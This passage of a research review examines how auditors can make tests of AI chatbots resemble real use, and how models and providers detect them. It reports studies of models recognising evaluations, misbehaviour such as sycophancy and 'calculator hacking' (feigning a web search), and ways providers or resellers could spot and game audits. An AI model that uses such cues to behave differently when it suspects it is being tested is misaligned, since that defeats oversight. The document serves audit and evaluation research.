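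| Relevant history | The WildChat conversations closest in meaning to the question | Lower |
| Profile | An invented description, such as a mayor who wants better public health in the village, with five personal facts | Usually higher |

Invented profiles came closest to matching the variety of answers that real accounts received, but they usually produced too much. Real conversations, surprisingly, produced too little. One possible reason is that a profile directly describes the person asking, while a random conversation may contain nothing relevant to choosing a restaurant. On one of the medical questions, the real accounts received all four possible answers, and only the profiles came close to that range, but the model still answered correctly more often with the profiles than with the real accounts.

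Simulated profiles can receive answers as varied as those real users get, yet with different content. If real customers hear about carmakers and clothing brands while the invented mayors and grandparents hear about medical suppliers and seed companies, the entropy could be identical without a single company in common. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend simulated profiles only if their distribution matches that of real users.

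They also ran 514 MMLU questions with ten simulated users for each method they tested. Scores varied more between these users than between repeated API runs without a history, and with Gemini, every simulated user scored lower than every run without a history. The variation was comparable to the 3.7-point gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. On 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini with a random history gave at least one answer that had not appeared in ten runs without a history. This figure is hard to interpret because another ten runs without a history would also have produced some new answers by chance.

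The study has other weaknesses. The 800 participants' chat apps differed from the API in more than user history, since an app can add hidden instructions and may know where the user is. Wang and colleagues did not test empty accounts in the same apps, so they can't tell how much of the 58-point difference for Tesla came from personal history. Their survey told ChatGPT users to switch memory on and invited them to fill in their custom instructions, which may have made the accounts more personalised than usual. They also picked four benchmark questions on which the API's answers already varied, so the results on those questions probably exaggerate the effect on a typical test.

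Only 800 of the 1,606 people who started the survey finished it. Some dropped out because they did not want to create an account or log in, and others because the chatbot was slow. The team checked the copied answers by examining 50 links to the original chats. Of the 32 that worked and showed the right question, 27 contained the expected response, and four contained earlier messages even though participants were supposed to start a new chat.

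### Differences between the app and the API

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, came closer to isolating the effect of the chat app. They had a language model, Kimi K2, play a user in conversations about subjects such as mania, psychosis and conspiracy theories. Kimi K2 used the same 14 openings with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, each through both the ChatGPT interface and the API. Two people graded every turn of the resulting 56 conversations, which were 20 turns each.

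GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcement of delusions, through the API as in the chat interface, and only about an eighth as much helpful behaviour, such as disagreement. Each combination of model and interface had just 14 conversations, and the simulated user responded to whatever the chatbot said, so a small early difference could grow over 20 turns.

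The McGill team found no consistent pattern across companies. The table gives the share of conversations that ended in a fully harmful answer.

| Product | API | Website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Claude | 2% | About 7% |
| Meta AI | No public API | 5% |

Each percentage comes from 60 conversations. The differences for Gemini and Claude could easily be due to chance, and Claude's is only four harmful answers versus one. ChatGPT's 24-point difference is about 2.7 times its standard error, if the conversations are treated as independent. But the website mostly served the free account a smaller model, GPT-5.3-mini, and occasionally a stronger one, GPT-5.5, while the team used GPT-5.3-chat through the API. The difference could come from the model, from extra safeguards on the website, or from both. The team also sent its API requests through an intermediary,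 OpenRouter, which might not return exactly what the companies' own APIs would.

An auditor who suspects a defeat device needs to know which of these explanations is right. If disclosed tests run through the API and covert ones through the app, their results could differ by 24 points even if the provider has not recognised any of the testers. The explanation matters little to an auditor who only wants to know what the public gets, because the public gets the whole product.

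Results also depend on when a model is tested. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 through the same API connection in August and again in October, and its behaviour reversed. When Google replaced one Gemini model with the next during the McGill audit, the overall rate of harmful answers rose only slightly, from 58% to 62%. But the rate fell from 10 of 12 to 4 of 12 for requests about self-harm, and rose from one of six to all six for requests about bullying children.

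### What a new account lacks

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* examines 2,050 stored memories from 80 regular ChatGPT users who donated their data. ChatGPT had created 96% of these memories without an explicit request from the user. About 28% contained personal data such as names, and 52% contained psychological information such as a goal, a belief or a fear. GPT-4o assigned these content labels, and it agreed with human annotators on only 74% of a sample of the personal-data labels, so these shares are approximate.

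A real customer who asks a chatbot about debt may have an account that already holds notes about a lost job, a plan to buy a house and a fear of failure. The personas that auditors have tried contain little of this. The false users who spent a day on ChatGPT and Replika had names, ages and hobbies, and the profiles in the study by Wang and colleagues mentioned grandchildren and glasses. The chatbot might mention free counselling to the real customer and not to a stranger, or the reverse, and a consumer organisation can't detect that difference if it tests only with an empty account.

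An auditor could tell the chatbot to remember that a persona rents a home and has lost a job. Only 4% of the memories in the donated data came from such requests, although 25 of the 80 users had made at least one. An account whose memories all came from explicit requests would therefore be unusual, and the provider could see this.

Letting memories build up naturally takes a lot of conversation. The 2,050 memories belonged to 65 of the users, or about 32 each, and came from chats containing about 350 messages per user. To match that, the consumer organisation's forty accounts would need about 14,000 messages before the 1,000 audit questions could begin. Many real customers probably have far fewer memories, since participants in the study needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. Fifteen of the 80 participants had none, so an account without memories isn't suspicious in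 itself.

### Which parts of an account to imitate

Some parts of an account can change the answers, and others matter mainly because they could reveal the auditor.

| Part of the account | Evidence that it affects answers | How it could reveal an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Memories and past conversations | Simulated histories changed recommendations and test scores through the API; their separate effect in the app is unknown | Memories that nearly all came from explicit requests, or a record of earlier tests |
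| Age of the account and pattern of use | OpenAI uses both to predict age, and restricts accounts when it is unsure | Several accounts that open and become active together |
| Plan and country | SpaceXAI says its moderation differs between paid, free and foreign accounts | A payment card that several accounts share |
| Email address, phone and device | Little, since the model doesn't ordinarily receive them | Sign-up checks already examine phones and devices |

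An auditor who cares only about validity should start with the memories, the plan and the country, and can ignore the email address, but one who fears being recognized has to attend to every row. The evidence for the last column is much weaker because it covers only what providers can observe. No published study has measured how often a provider could distinguish persona accounts from real ones, or how many customers it would wrongly flag. Wang and colleagues tested simulated histories that never belonged to accounts, so their results provide no evidence about detection.

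Outside researchers could run part of such a test by mixing the messages and memories of auditors' accounts with those of donated ones and seeing whether a detector can tell them apart. They couldn't test payment cards, devices and sign-up records this way, because only the provider has these for its ordinary customers.

A longer history could even make an account easier to detect. Having a language model write months of small talk may give the account a more realistic memory, but may also give the provider hundreds more chances to notice that the messages don't read like a real customer's.

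## Audit prompts that resemble real conversations

The simplest way to make an audit prompt resemble a real user's is to reuse one that a real user wrote. This preserves the topic, wording, length and number of turns. But AI companies hold nearly all real user conversations and rarely share them. Outsiders can reuse conversations from the few public collections, rewrite them, or have a language model imitate users, but each of these methods makes the prompts somewhat less realistic.

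### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a way for OpenAI to predict how often a new model will misbehave once the public has it. The method, which they published in June 2026, has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep everything that came before each message and delete everything after it, including the answer the user received.
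2. Have the new model answer the message.
3. Search the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Have a language model grade each answer for every tracked kind of misbehaviour. The share of bad answers is the forecast.
5. After the release, grade the new model's real answers in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

Suppose a customer sent three messages about a loan and the sample included the second. The new model would be given the first message, the old model's reply and the second message, and would generate its own reply. The simulation stops there because the customer's third message responded to the old model's answer. In early experiments, simulating further turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

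The team analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including invented facts and help with violent crime. The sample left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

They compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test made up of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). Across all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

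Both tests used real people's words, so the realism of individual prompts doesn't explain the difference. Challenging Prompts over-represents difficult requests, while the simulation samples them about as often as they occur. An auditor who collects only the most revealing real questions about debt has the same problem, because a set of genuine questions can still be atypical.

The simulation predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, it did no better on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The team also revised its forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, though before anyone on the team had looked at the results.

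Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate was 11.0, so a forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of only about three.

Such errors came mainly from differences between the simulated set-up and the live product, not from the conversations. The team also had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations, which removed any mismatch between old and new users, and the largest errors remained. Without the differences in set-up, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. An outside auditor who sends an exact copy of a conversation through the API instead of the app could run into the same problem.

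### Whether the model notices the simulation

Williams and colleagues also checked whether the simulated conversations looked like tests. They gave complete conversations to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each conversation was ordinary use or an evaluation.

| Conversations | Share that GPT-5.2 classified as evaluations |
|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% |
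| Six groups of conventional tests | 98.9% to 100% |

The detection rate was at least 93 percentage points higher than the false-positive rate for conventional tests, but essentially the same as the false-positive rate for the simulation. GPT-5.2 seemed to rely on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the ordinary customers it mistook for testers were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

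This is good evidence that reused conversations avoid the usual signs of a test. It is weaker evidence that they are indistinguishable from live ones, because the researchers asked a general question and did not train a detector to spot the simulation. OpenAI also ran the test on its own model, so only the model had to be unaware of it, whereas an outsider would also have to disguise the accounts.

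Conversations in which the model uses tools are harder to reproduce, because the answer depends on files and websites that may have changed. The team tried to reproduce about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, using a second language model to imitate the tools' responses. Another model was then given a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model also had the original session, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, that rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Few outside auditors could get all of these for a customer's session.

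### WildChat, a public substitute

WildChat contains about one million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their anonymised chats published. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether outsiders could run a deployment simulation with such data. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 of these conversations and had recent OpenAI models rewrite the final answer in each. Because they work at OpenAI, they could compare the results with real traffic.

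Forecasts from WildChat were less accurate than those from recent ChatGPT conversations, but still useful. According to Williams and colleagues, they were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for the ChatGPT forecasts. If the WildChat forecast for a model is 20 misbehaving answers per 100,000, an error of that size would put the real figure at about 8 or 49. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time.

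For misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks, such as false claims about what a tool had returned, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as for the other categories. Old prompts can still reveal new behaviour, though. They brought out calculator hacking, which was new with GPT-5.1, at close to the real rate.

Outside auditors also usually can't see the model's private reasoning, which helps a grader decide whether a false statement was deliberate. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for deceptive and similar behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, but the difference could be due to chance.

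WildChat differs from current use in several ways. Its topics and wording are two to three years old. People who know that researchers will publish their chats may avoid private subjects, and debt could well be one of them. The conversations are also short. About 67% of those in the sample had only one or two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll also sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to judge the answers. For the 11 models they could compare, the ranking almost matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models with invented conversations. The researchers are unsure why. Both methods may measure the same general quality. If so, auditors may not need realistic prompts just to rank models, though they still need them to learn how often customers get bad advice.

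### Why published prompts are easy to recognise

The prompts in WildChat came from real users, but anyone can download the collection, including the providers that an auditor wants to test. AI developers probably know it well, because researchers have built several benchmarks from it. A provider could compare incoming messages with the collection. Matching a common message like "hello" wouldn't help it identify an auditor, but a forty-word question about a particular loan that matched would almost certainly come from a researcher. The distance V between audit queries and ordinary ones is therefore close to 1 for long prompts sent word for word, however natural each prompt sounds.

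The number of prompts can also reveal an audit. An auditor needs about 100,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a failure that occurs three times in 100,000. The consumer organisation with forty accounts would have to hold 2,500 conversations on each. It needs far fewer to show that a chatbot mentions free counselling in four answers out of ten, so it could use each question sparingly.

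In a chat app, an auditor can reproduce the first message of a conversation exactly, but not a later message with its original context, because the auditor can write only the user's side. That requires an API, which usually accepts a whole conversation, including the old model's answers, but is more conspicuous.

### Simulated users and templates

An auditor can avoid exact matches by generating new prompts. A chatbot can easily be told to play the user, but it has been trained to write clear, complete answers, while real users' messages are often unclear and incomplete. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous and colleagues (2025) instead trained models on real users' turns from WildChat to produce the user's next message. In conversations about coding and maths, GPT-4o scored 57.4% when one of these simulators played the user and 74.6% when an ordinary chatbot did. Realism can therefore change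 a test's result even if the model doesn't detect that it is being tested.

A trained simulator can also respond to whatever the chatbot says, which a stored conversation cannot do. The auditor still has to decide what the simulated customer wants, so the simulator matches real conversations better in wording and length than in the mix of topics.

*IssueBench* (Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measures political bias in writing assistance, and takes both its templates and its political issues from real users' prompts. It combines 3,916 templates, such as a request for a blog post about some subject, with 212 issues. Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative version, which makes about 2.49 million prompts.

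Templates let the auditor change one thing at a time. A consumer organisation could put "credit card debt" and "mortgage arrears" into the same real request and know that any consistent difference in the answers came from the subject. But the full set gives every issue the same number of prompts, while real users ask about some issues far more often than others. A provider that can link the 212 versions of one template could also easily recognise them as a set.

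### Rewriting prompts in different styles

In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) rewrite existing messages in the styles of invented people. They built the system for producing training data, not for auditing, but they also measured how recognisable its output is.

Language models first wrote 743,010 profiles. Each has background details, such as age, job, country and native language, and a typing style that covers capitalization, punctuation, emoji, abbreviations and typos. The software picks a profile for an existing conversation, and a language model rewrites the user's messages in that profile's typing style, ideally without changing the request. The software hides numbers, web addresses, code and quoted text from the rewriting model and puts them back afterwards. The result is about 1.24 million conversations in 85 languages.

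For messages that a language model had written in the first place, the rewriting helped.

| Feature | Before rewriting | After rewriting | Real WildChat users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message starts with a lower-case letter | 0.5% | 43% | 27% |
| No punctuation at the end | 3% | 47% | 55% |

A classifier that used only writing style could distinguish the original messages from real ones 91.3% of the time, and the rewritten ones 76.2% of the time. Classifiers that also used content could still separate the rewritten messages from real ones, because the two sets were about different topics.

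The rewriting made messages from real people less realistic. A trained classifier distinguished real WildChat messages from their rewritten versions with 84.6% accuracy, compared with 75.9% for plain paraphrases with no invented persona, so the added personality made the messages easier to identify. If half of the messages were real and the classifier judged each one separately, its detection rate was about 69 percentage points above its false-positive rate. An auditor who rewrites a WildChat question to prevent an exact match may therefore give the provider another way to detect the audit.

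People were much worse at spotting the difference. In a small study with 11 responses, experts attributed 59% of the rewritten messages and 71% of the real ones to humans, and were right 55% of the time overall. Language models acting as judges attributed 83% to 89% of the rewritten messages to humans and did no better than chance. An auditor who reads through the prompts, or asks a chatbot whether they look natural, could easily approve prompts that a trained detector would catch.

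Doan and colleagues also measured how much the messages in a set differ from one another in style, which matters if a provider looks for patterns across many prompts. Rewriting raised this measure from 0.274 to 0.744 for one synthetic collection. Real WildChat messages scored 0.857, and rewriting them lowered the score to 0.737. Even with hundreds of thousands of different profiles, the rewritten messages were more alike than those of real users.

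The rewriting can also change the question. By a strict standard, 74% of the rewritten messages made exactly the same request as the original, while 18.5% added something. In one example, a tourist asked about cheap things to do in the Belgian city of Genk, and the rewritten message added a comparison with Vienna and a demand for little-known places. In an audit of debt advice, a rewritten message might add that the renter distrusts advisers. If the chatbot then failed to mention counselling, the auditor couldn't tell whether the renting or the distrust was the reason. The auditor could avoid this by rewriting a message once and then changing only "renter" to "homeowner".

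These methods match different features of ordinary use:

| Source of the prompts | Topic | Wording | Length | Number of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent conversations, as in the study by Williams and colleagues | Matched, apart from excluded kinds of use | Matched | Matched | Matched up to the chosen message, but the user never responds to the new answer |
| WildChat, word for word | Matched to volunteers in 2023 and 2024 | Genuine but public | Matched to the same volunteers | Mostly one or two user messages |
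| Trained user simulator | Chosen by the auditor | Learned from real users | Learned from real users | Flexible, since the simulator can respond |
| PersonaFactory | Taken from the original message, sometimes with additions | Imitated, with more emoji than real users | Rarely shorter than the original, even for personas who write briefly | Taken from the original, up to three user messages |
| *IssueBench* | Real subjects, but not in real proportions | Real templates, each used many times | Set by the template | One |

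### Checking which model an API serves

Some auditors use ordinary-looking prompts to check whether a company that sells access to a model is secretly substituting a cheaper one. A company that recognises a test prompt can send it to the genuine model and pass.

Zhu and colleagues designed their rank-based test with this evasion in mind. It takes its prompts from WildChat and sends each one to the service only once. Another test in their comparison sends ten prompts ten times each, and the repetition could reveal that it is an audit.

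The test needs a number that describes how typical an answer is of the genuine model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The auditor runs a copy of the genuine model and looks up where each token of the answer stood in its order of preference. The score is the average of the logarithms of these positions,

score = (ln k₁ + ln k₂ + … + ln k_T) / T,

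where k₁ is the position of the first token and T is the number of tokens. An answer made entirely of the model's first choices scores 0. If a three-token answer used the first, first and fourth choices, its score would be (0 + 0 + 1.39) / 3, or about 0.46.

The auditor then compares the service's answer with answers from the genuine copy. Suppose the copy answers the same prompt ten times, and the scores are

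0, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.23, 0.31, 0.37, 0.46, 0.60 and 0.75.

The service's score of 0.46 is higher than seven of these and equal to one. Its rank is (7 + U) / 10, where U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks the tie. If U is 0.5, the rank is 0.75, which is unremarkable for one prompt. Over many prompts, though, the ranks of a genuine service should spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The Cramér–von Mises test measures how uneven they are. With n ranks in increasing order, r₁ to r_n, it calculates

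ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r_i]².

Suppose four prompts give ranks of 0.75, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. The formula gives 0.72 for these ranks, compared with 0.02 for perfectly even ranks (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875). If the service were running the same model, a value above 0.45 would occur less than 5% of the time, so the auditor would conclude that it is probably running a different one.

The rank-based test is meant to have a false-alarm rate of 5%. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same models on a different type of graphics chip, the test flagged them in about 6% to 9% of trials. It flagged Llama in 96% of trials on one commercial service and 99% on another, but it cannot distinguish a cheaper model from a difference in settings.

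The prompts match ordinary traffic in topic and wording, but other features of the requests may not. In their experiments, Zhu and colleagues limited every answer to 30 tokens, far shorter than most customers would want, and a service can see that limit. WildChat is public, which could help a service recognise the prompts. The researchers did not measure whether a service could recognise their queries, and they acknowledge that they have not tested the method against a company that knows how it works. The test also requires a copy of the genuine model, so it works only for models whose developers have published them.

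### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that identifies a model by its answers about facts it only just knows. The test needs only the developer's official API, so it also works for models such as Claude and GPT. Most models agree on famous facts and answer very obscure questions inconsistently. On questions between these extremes, a model often gives the same answer every time while other models give different ones. The answer doesn't have to be right, because a mistake that one model always repeats identifies it just as well.

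The auditor first has the official model propose obscure numerical facts, such as the boiling point of a little-known chemical, and keeps those on which it answers consistently. The auditor then asks these questions again to measure how often the model contradicts itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on 1.3% of 224 questions. Because that measurement could be low by chance, the auditor assumes that the true rate could be as high as about 4.4%, and flags a seller whose answers differ from the official model's stored answers significantly more often than that. On one platform, 43.8% of the answers differed.

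In trials with 16 models, the test detected all 155 substitutions that could plausibly save a seller money. It raised no false alarms in 16 checks of genuine models or in 28 later checks. When a simulated seller used a budget model for only some requests, the test detected this 95% of the time once the share of those requests reached 15% to 34%, depending on the models. These figures assume that the seller chooses requests at random. The test can't detect substitution by a seller that recognises its questions and always sends them to the genuine model.

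Fang and colleagues then checked 28 model offerings on six reselling platforms and flagged seven, six of which were sold as Claude. Two of the seven were close to the threshold. The test had raised no false alarms in 44 checks, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%, which would produce about two false alarms among 28 honest offerings. Seven flags is more than that, but the test can't identify why an offering's answers are inconsistent with the official model's.

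The standard version of this test does not look much like ordinary use. It sends up to ten fill-in-the-blank questions at a time from one field, with instructions for formatting the answers. Fang and colleagues also tried a version with a single question in natural language. This version detected all ten substitutions they tried, with no false alarms in five checks, so the unusual format isn't essential. An auditor can also generate new questions for each test so a seller can't match them against a published list.

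The topics are harder to disguise. A customer might ask for one boiling point, but few customers would ask for dozens and then move on to chromosome counts and the half-lives of drugs. Asking the questions one at a time, from accounts the seller can't link, would hide this pattern better than rewording them.

### Unofficial sellers that failed recognisable tests

An audit with conspicuous prompts can still reveal that a seller has substituted another model, if the seller isn't looking for tests. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) investigated unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers don't offer them. It identified 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. If a service secretly substitutes another model, the results in papers that relied on it may describe the wrong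 one.

The team bought access from three of the sellers and tested eight models on each. It kept the test covert by not contacting the sellers, since contact might have changed their behaviour. But it did not disguise the prompts, which came from well-known benchmarks and from LLMmap, a tool that identifies a model by its answers to a fixed set of questions.

Of the 24 offerings, 11 (45.8%) failed the identification test. Two sellers' versions of GPT-5, for example, gave answers most like those of GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model. Three more appeared to be the right model but gave unusually different answers. In a separate check with known models, the tool missed 5% of substitutes and wrongly flagged 3% of genuine ones. At that 3% rate, 24 honest offerings would produce about one failure, so 11 is strong evidence that something was wrong. However, a match with another model doesn't prove that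 the seller was using it.

As in the GAO's tests, failures are informative even if the questions were recognisable, but a pass is less reassuring. Two of the sellers passed the identification test for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but their versions answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own API. The third seller's version, which the tool also identified as Gemini 2.5 Flash, did equally badly.

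An auditor would see this pattern if sellers recognised the identification questions and sent only those to the genuine model. But an ordinary fault or a restrictive setting could also have spoiled the medical answers, and the near-identical scores at all three sellers might mean that they share a supplier. Zhang and colleagues could not determine the cause. An auditor could learn more by applying an identification test to the medical answers, because a seller could not then pass by handling the identification questions differently.

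## Experiments on telling test prompts from real ones

Most evidence on how easily tests can be recognised comes from asking language models to spot them. The first large study, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025), collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and had nine leading models sort tests from real use. After reading a transcript, each model answered short questions, such as whether the conversation had been an evaluation. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best AUC in that study was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent transcripts, in which the model carries out a longer task with tools.

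Needham and colleagues started with 28 questions, kept the five that worked best for their cost with GPT-4.1, and asked every model those five. Li and colleagues suspected that this underestimated the other models. Their own list has 20 questions, including four from the earlier study. Seventeen ask directly about testing, and three are indirect, such as whether anyone would suffer if the answer were subtly wrong. For each model, the team tried every combination of up to five questions on a fifth of the transcripts and kept the best combination. A transcript's score is the share of those questions that the model answers with "evaluation".

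The new collection has 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. Across 12 models, the AUC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones, and Google's AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.87. All 12 predate Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which may well do better still.

These scores depend on the transcripts and the questions as well as the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 0.83 on the earlier collection. Rewording a question can also reverse a model's answer. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 transcripts from two sets of work-like tests and asked whether the motive behind them was to finish a practical task or to measure performance. It almost never chose measurement. When they asked where the same transcripts came from, its answer was nearly always a test.

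Some of the cues are in the assistant's answers, which the auditor doesn't write. Six models judged one another's real conversations, and all six rated those with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Which model had answered explained about 11% of the variation in scores, and replacing up to nine of the last messages didn't remove the effect. An auditor who replays a stored conversation therefore includes cues from the model that first answered it.

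Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on how well a model would spot tests without being asked to, provided it answers honestly. They took their real conversations from public sources, which probably don't match any one provider's traffic.

### Cues in the task and cues in the setting

A model can recognise a test from the task the user wants done or from the setting, which includes the hidden instructions, the tools, and how the user and tools respond. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, separated the two in an experiment with coding assistants.

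*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used real sessions of the institute's staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. One language model summarised the tasks, and another re-enacted them in a simulation, playing the user and generating the tools' responses. The real and simulated sessions therefore contained the same kinds of task. A further set of simulations gave the tested model chances to sabotage AI safety research, a situation that few people encounter in their ordinary work.

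The team then showed each model one real and one simulated session and asked which was more likely to be a test. For ordinary tasks, most models did worse than guessing, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The team had made the setting this realistic by inspecting Claude Code's requests and copying its tools. The models still recognised the sabotage scenarios, often because the stakes were so high.

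A test may still be useful when a model recognises it from the task. Souly and colleagues point out that a model that treats a task as a likely test should do so for real users too, so the test can still predict its behaviour if real users make the same requests. A question about credit card debt gives almost no sign of a test, because customers ask it every day. GAO's requests for help with an attack gave a strong sign, but the same requests would give that sign if they came from a terrorist.

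Models also mention tests less often when they aren't asked about them. Across the institute's scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases, or 36.3% when it reasoned before answering. The figures for the Opus 4.5 preview were 12.7% and 17.1%. These are minimum rates of suspicion, since a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

### Attempts to make tests more realistic

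In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (September 2026), Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues tried two ways of making simulated tests more realistic in Petri, the Anthropic tool mentioned earlier. In the first, critique refinement, the simulator drafts its next message, a copy of the model under test criticises the draft, and the simulator revises it. The copy then picks the version that looks most like real use. In the main experiment, the simulator wrote four drafts at every turn and revised each one twice. The second method runs the model inside a real coding product, such as Claude Code, so that the model receives genuine instructions and tool descriptions.

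The team measured a "realism win rate", how often the model ranks a test as more realistic than a real transcript. A model that can't tell them apart would produce a rate of 50%. Subtracting the rate from 100% gives roughly the AUC, so a win rate of 10% corresponds to an AUC of about 0.90.

| Model under test | Standard test | With critique refinement | Standard coding test | Coding test inside the real product |
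|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Both methods helped, but the models still recognised most of the tests. The gains from the real product were statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Using both methods in coding tests worked best and raised the rate for GPT-5.5 to 9%.

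Ahlqvist and colleagues also re-created 50 real coding sessions from their opening messages, so both versions had the same task. Neither method on its own raised the win rate to 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. These models could apparently recognise a simulation from its setting alone, which the models in the institute's experiment could barely do. The newer models may be better at it, but the simulations and real sessions also differed between the two experiments.

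More realistic tests sometimes strayed from their purpose. For the tests of GPT-5.5, the score for following instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, because GPT-5.5 usually ignored a test's purpose when criticising it. Realism still improved among the tests that kept to their purpose. An auditor who rewrites a question about debt to make it look natural could similarly remove any reason for the chatbot to mention counselling.

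Critique refinement has another drawback for outsiders. With a commercial chatbot, the copy that criticises the drafts runs on the provider's servers, so the provider would receive drafts of the audit along with a request to make them look real.

These results probably overstate how easily a model would recognise a consumer organisation's audit. The simulations run for up to 30 turns and include made-up documents, colleagues and tool responses, so they contain many more signs of a test than a single question about debt does.

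### Prompts written by a language model

An auditor who needs hundreds of questions may have a language model write them, though the questions will be less varied. *RealityTest* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), another project of the UK institute, showed 784 people from 49 countries the end of a conversation, for example with a customer service agent or a match on a dating site, and asked what they would say next to find out whether the other party was an AI. It collected 3,152 typed or spoken replies in five languages. Only 31% asked directly. Others tried questions such as "Are you married?" or "Can we video call?"

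To measure variety, the team converted each reply into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between two replies with vectors u and v is

1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is close to 0 if they mean the same thing and close to 1 if they are unrelated. The average distance was 0.85 between the human replies and 0.53 between 100 machine-written questions. The team drew 10,000 random samples of 100 human replies, and none had an average as low as 0.53. Some of the human variety came from people who misunderstood the instructions or didn't ask anything. But the average was still 0.78 among replies that asked directly.

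Such sameness could reveal that a set of questions is a test, and it can also distort the audit's findings. For typed questions, phrasing explained 26% of the variation in whether a model's replies disclosed that it was an AI, compared with 18% for the choice of model.

Single real messages also differ from machine-written ones. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), a language model rated how much each of 998 real WildChat messages and its machine reconstruction resembled a user's writing. The real message scored higher in 63% of pairs, lower in 12%, and the same in the rest.

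A trained detector can do far better than this. For *ConvApparel*, Google researchers Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) collected 4,146 conversations in which paid participants shopped for clothes with a chatbot, and another 3,549 produced by three kinds of simulated shopper. They then compared ways of telling the people from the simulations.

| Detector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always answering "human" | About 54% |
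| A Gemini model with instructions but no training | 57% |
| A simple classifier based on single words and word pairs | 92% |
| The same Gemini model after training on examples | 99% |

The untrained model did barely better than always giving the same answer, much like the language models used to judge PersonaFactory's messages. A classifier based only on word choice was right more than 90% of the time.

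One version of the detector was trained only on simulated shoppers that followed written instructions. It caught just 4% of the conversations by a more realistic simulator, which Meshi and colleagues had trained on real shoppers' messages. A version trained on the realistic simulator caught 96% of the cruder one's conversations. A provider that trains its detector on crude audits might therefore miss a more realistic one.

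How well simulated users pass as real ones also depends on the subject of the conversation. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compares simulated users with 1,000 real conversations across 16 kinds of chatbot use and reports that the simulations miss some behaviour specific to particular fields. A simulator that is convincing as a shopper may therefore be unconvincing as someone in debt.

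### Real prompts from the wrong users

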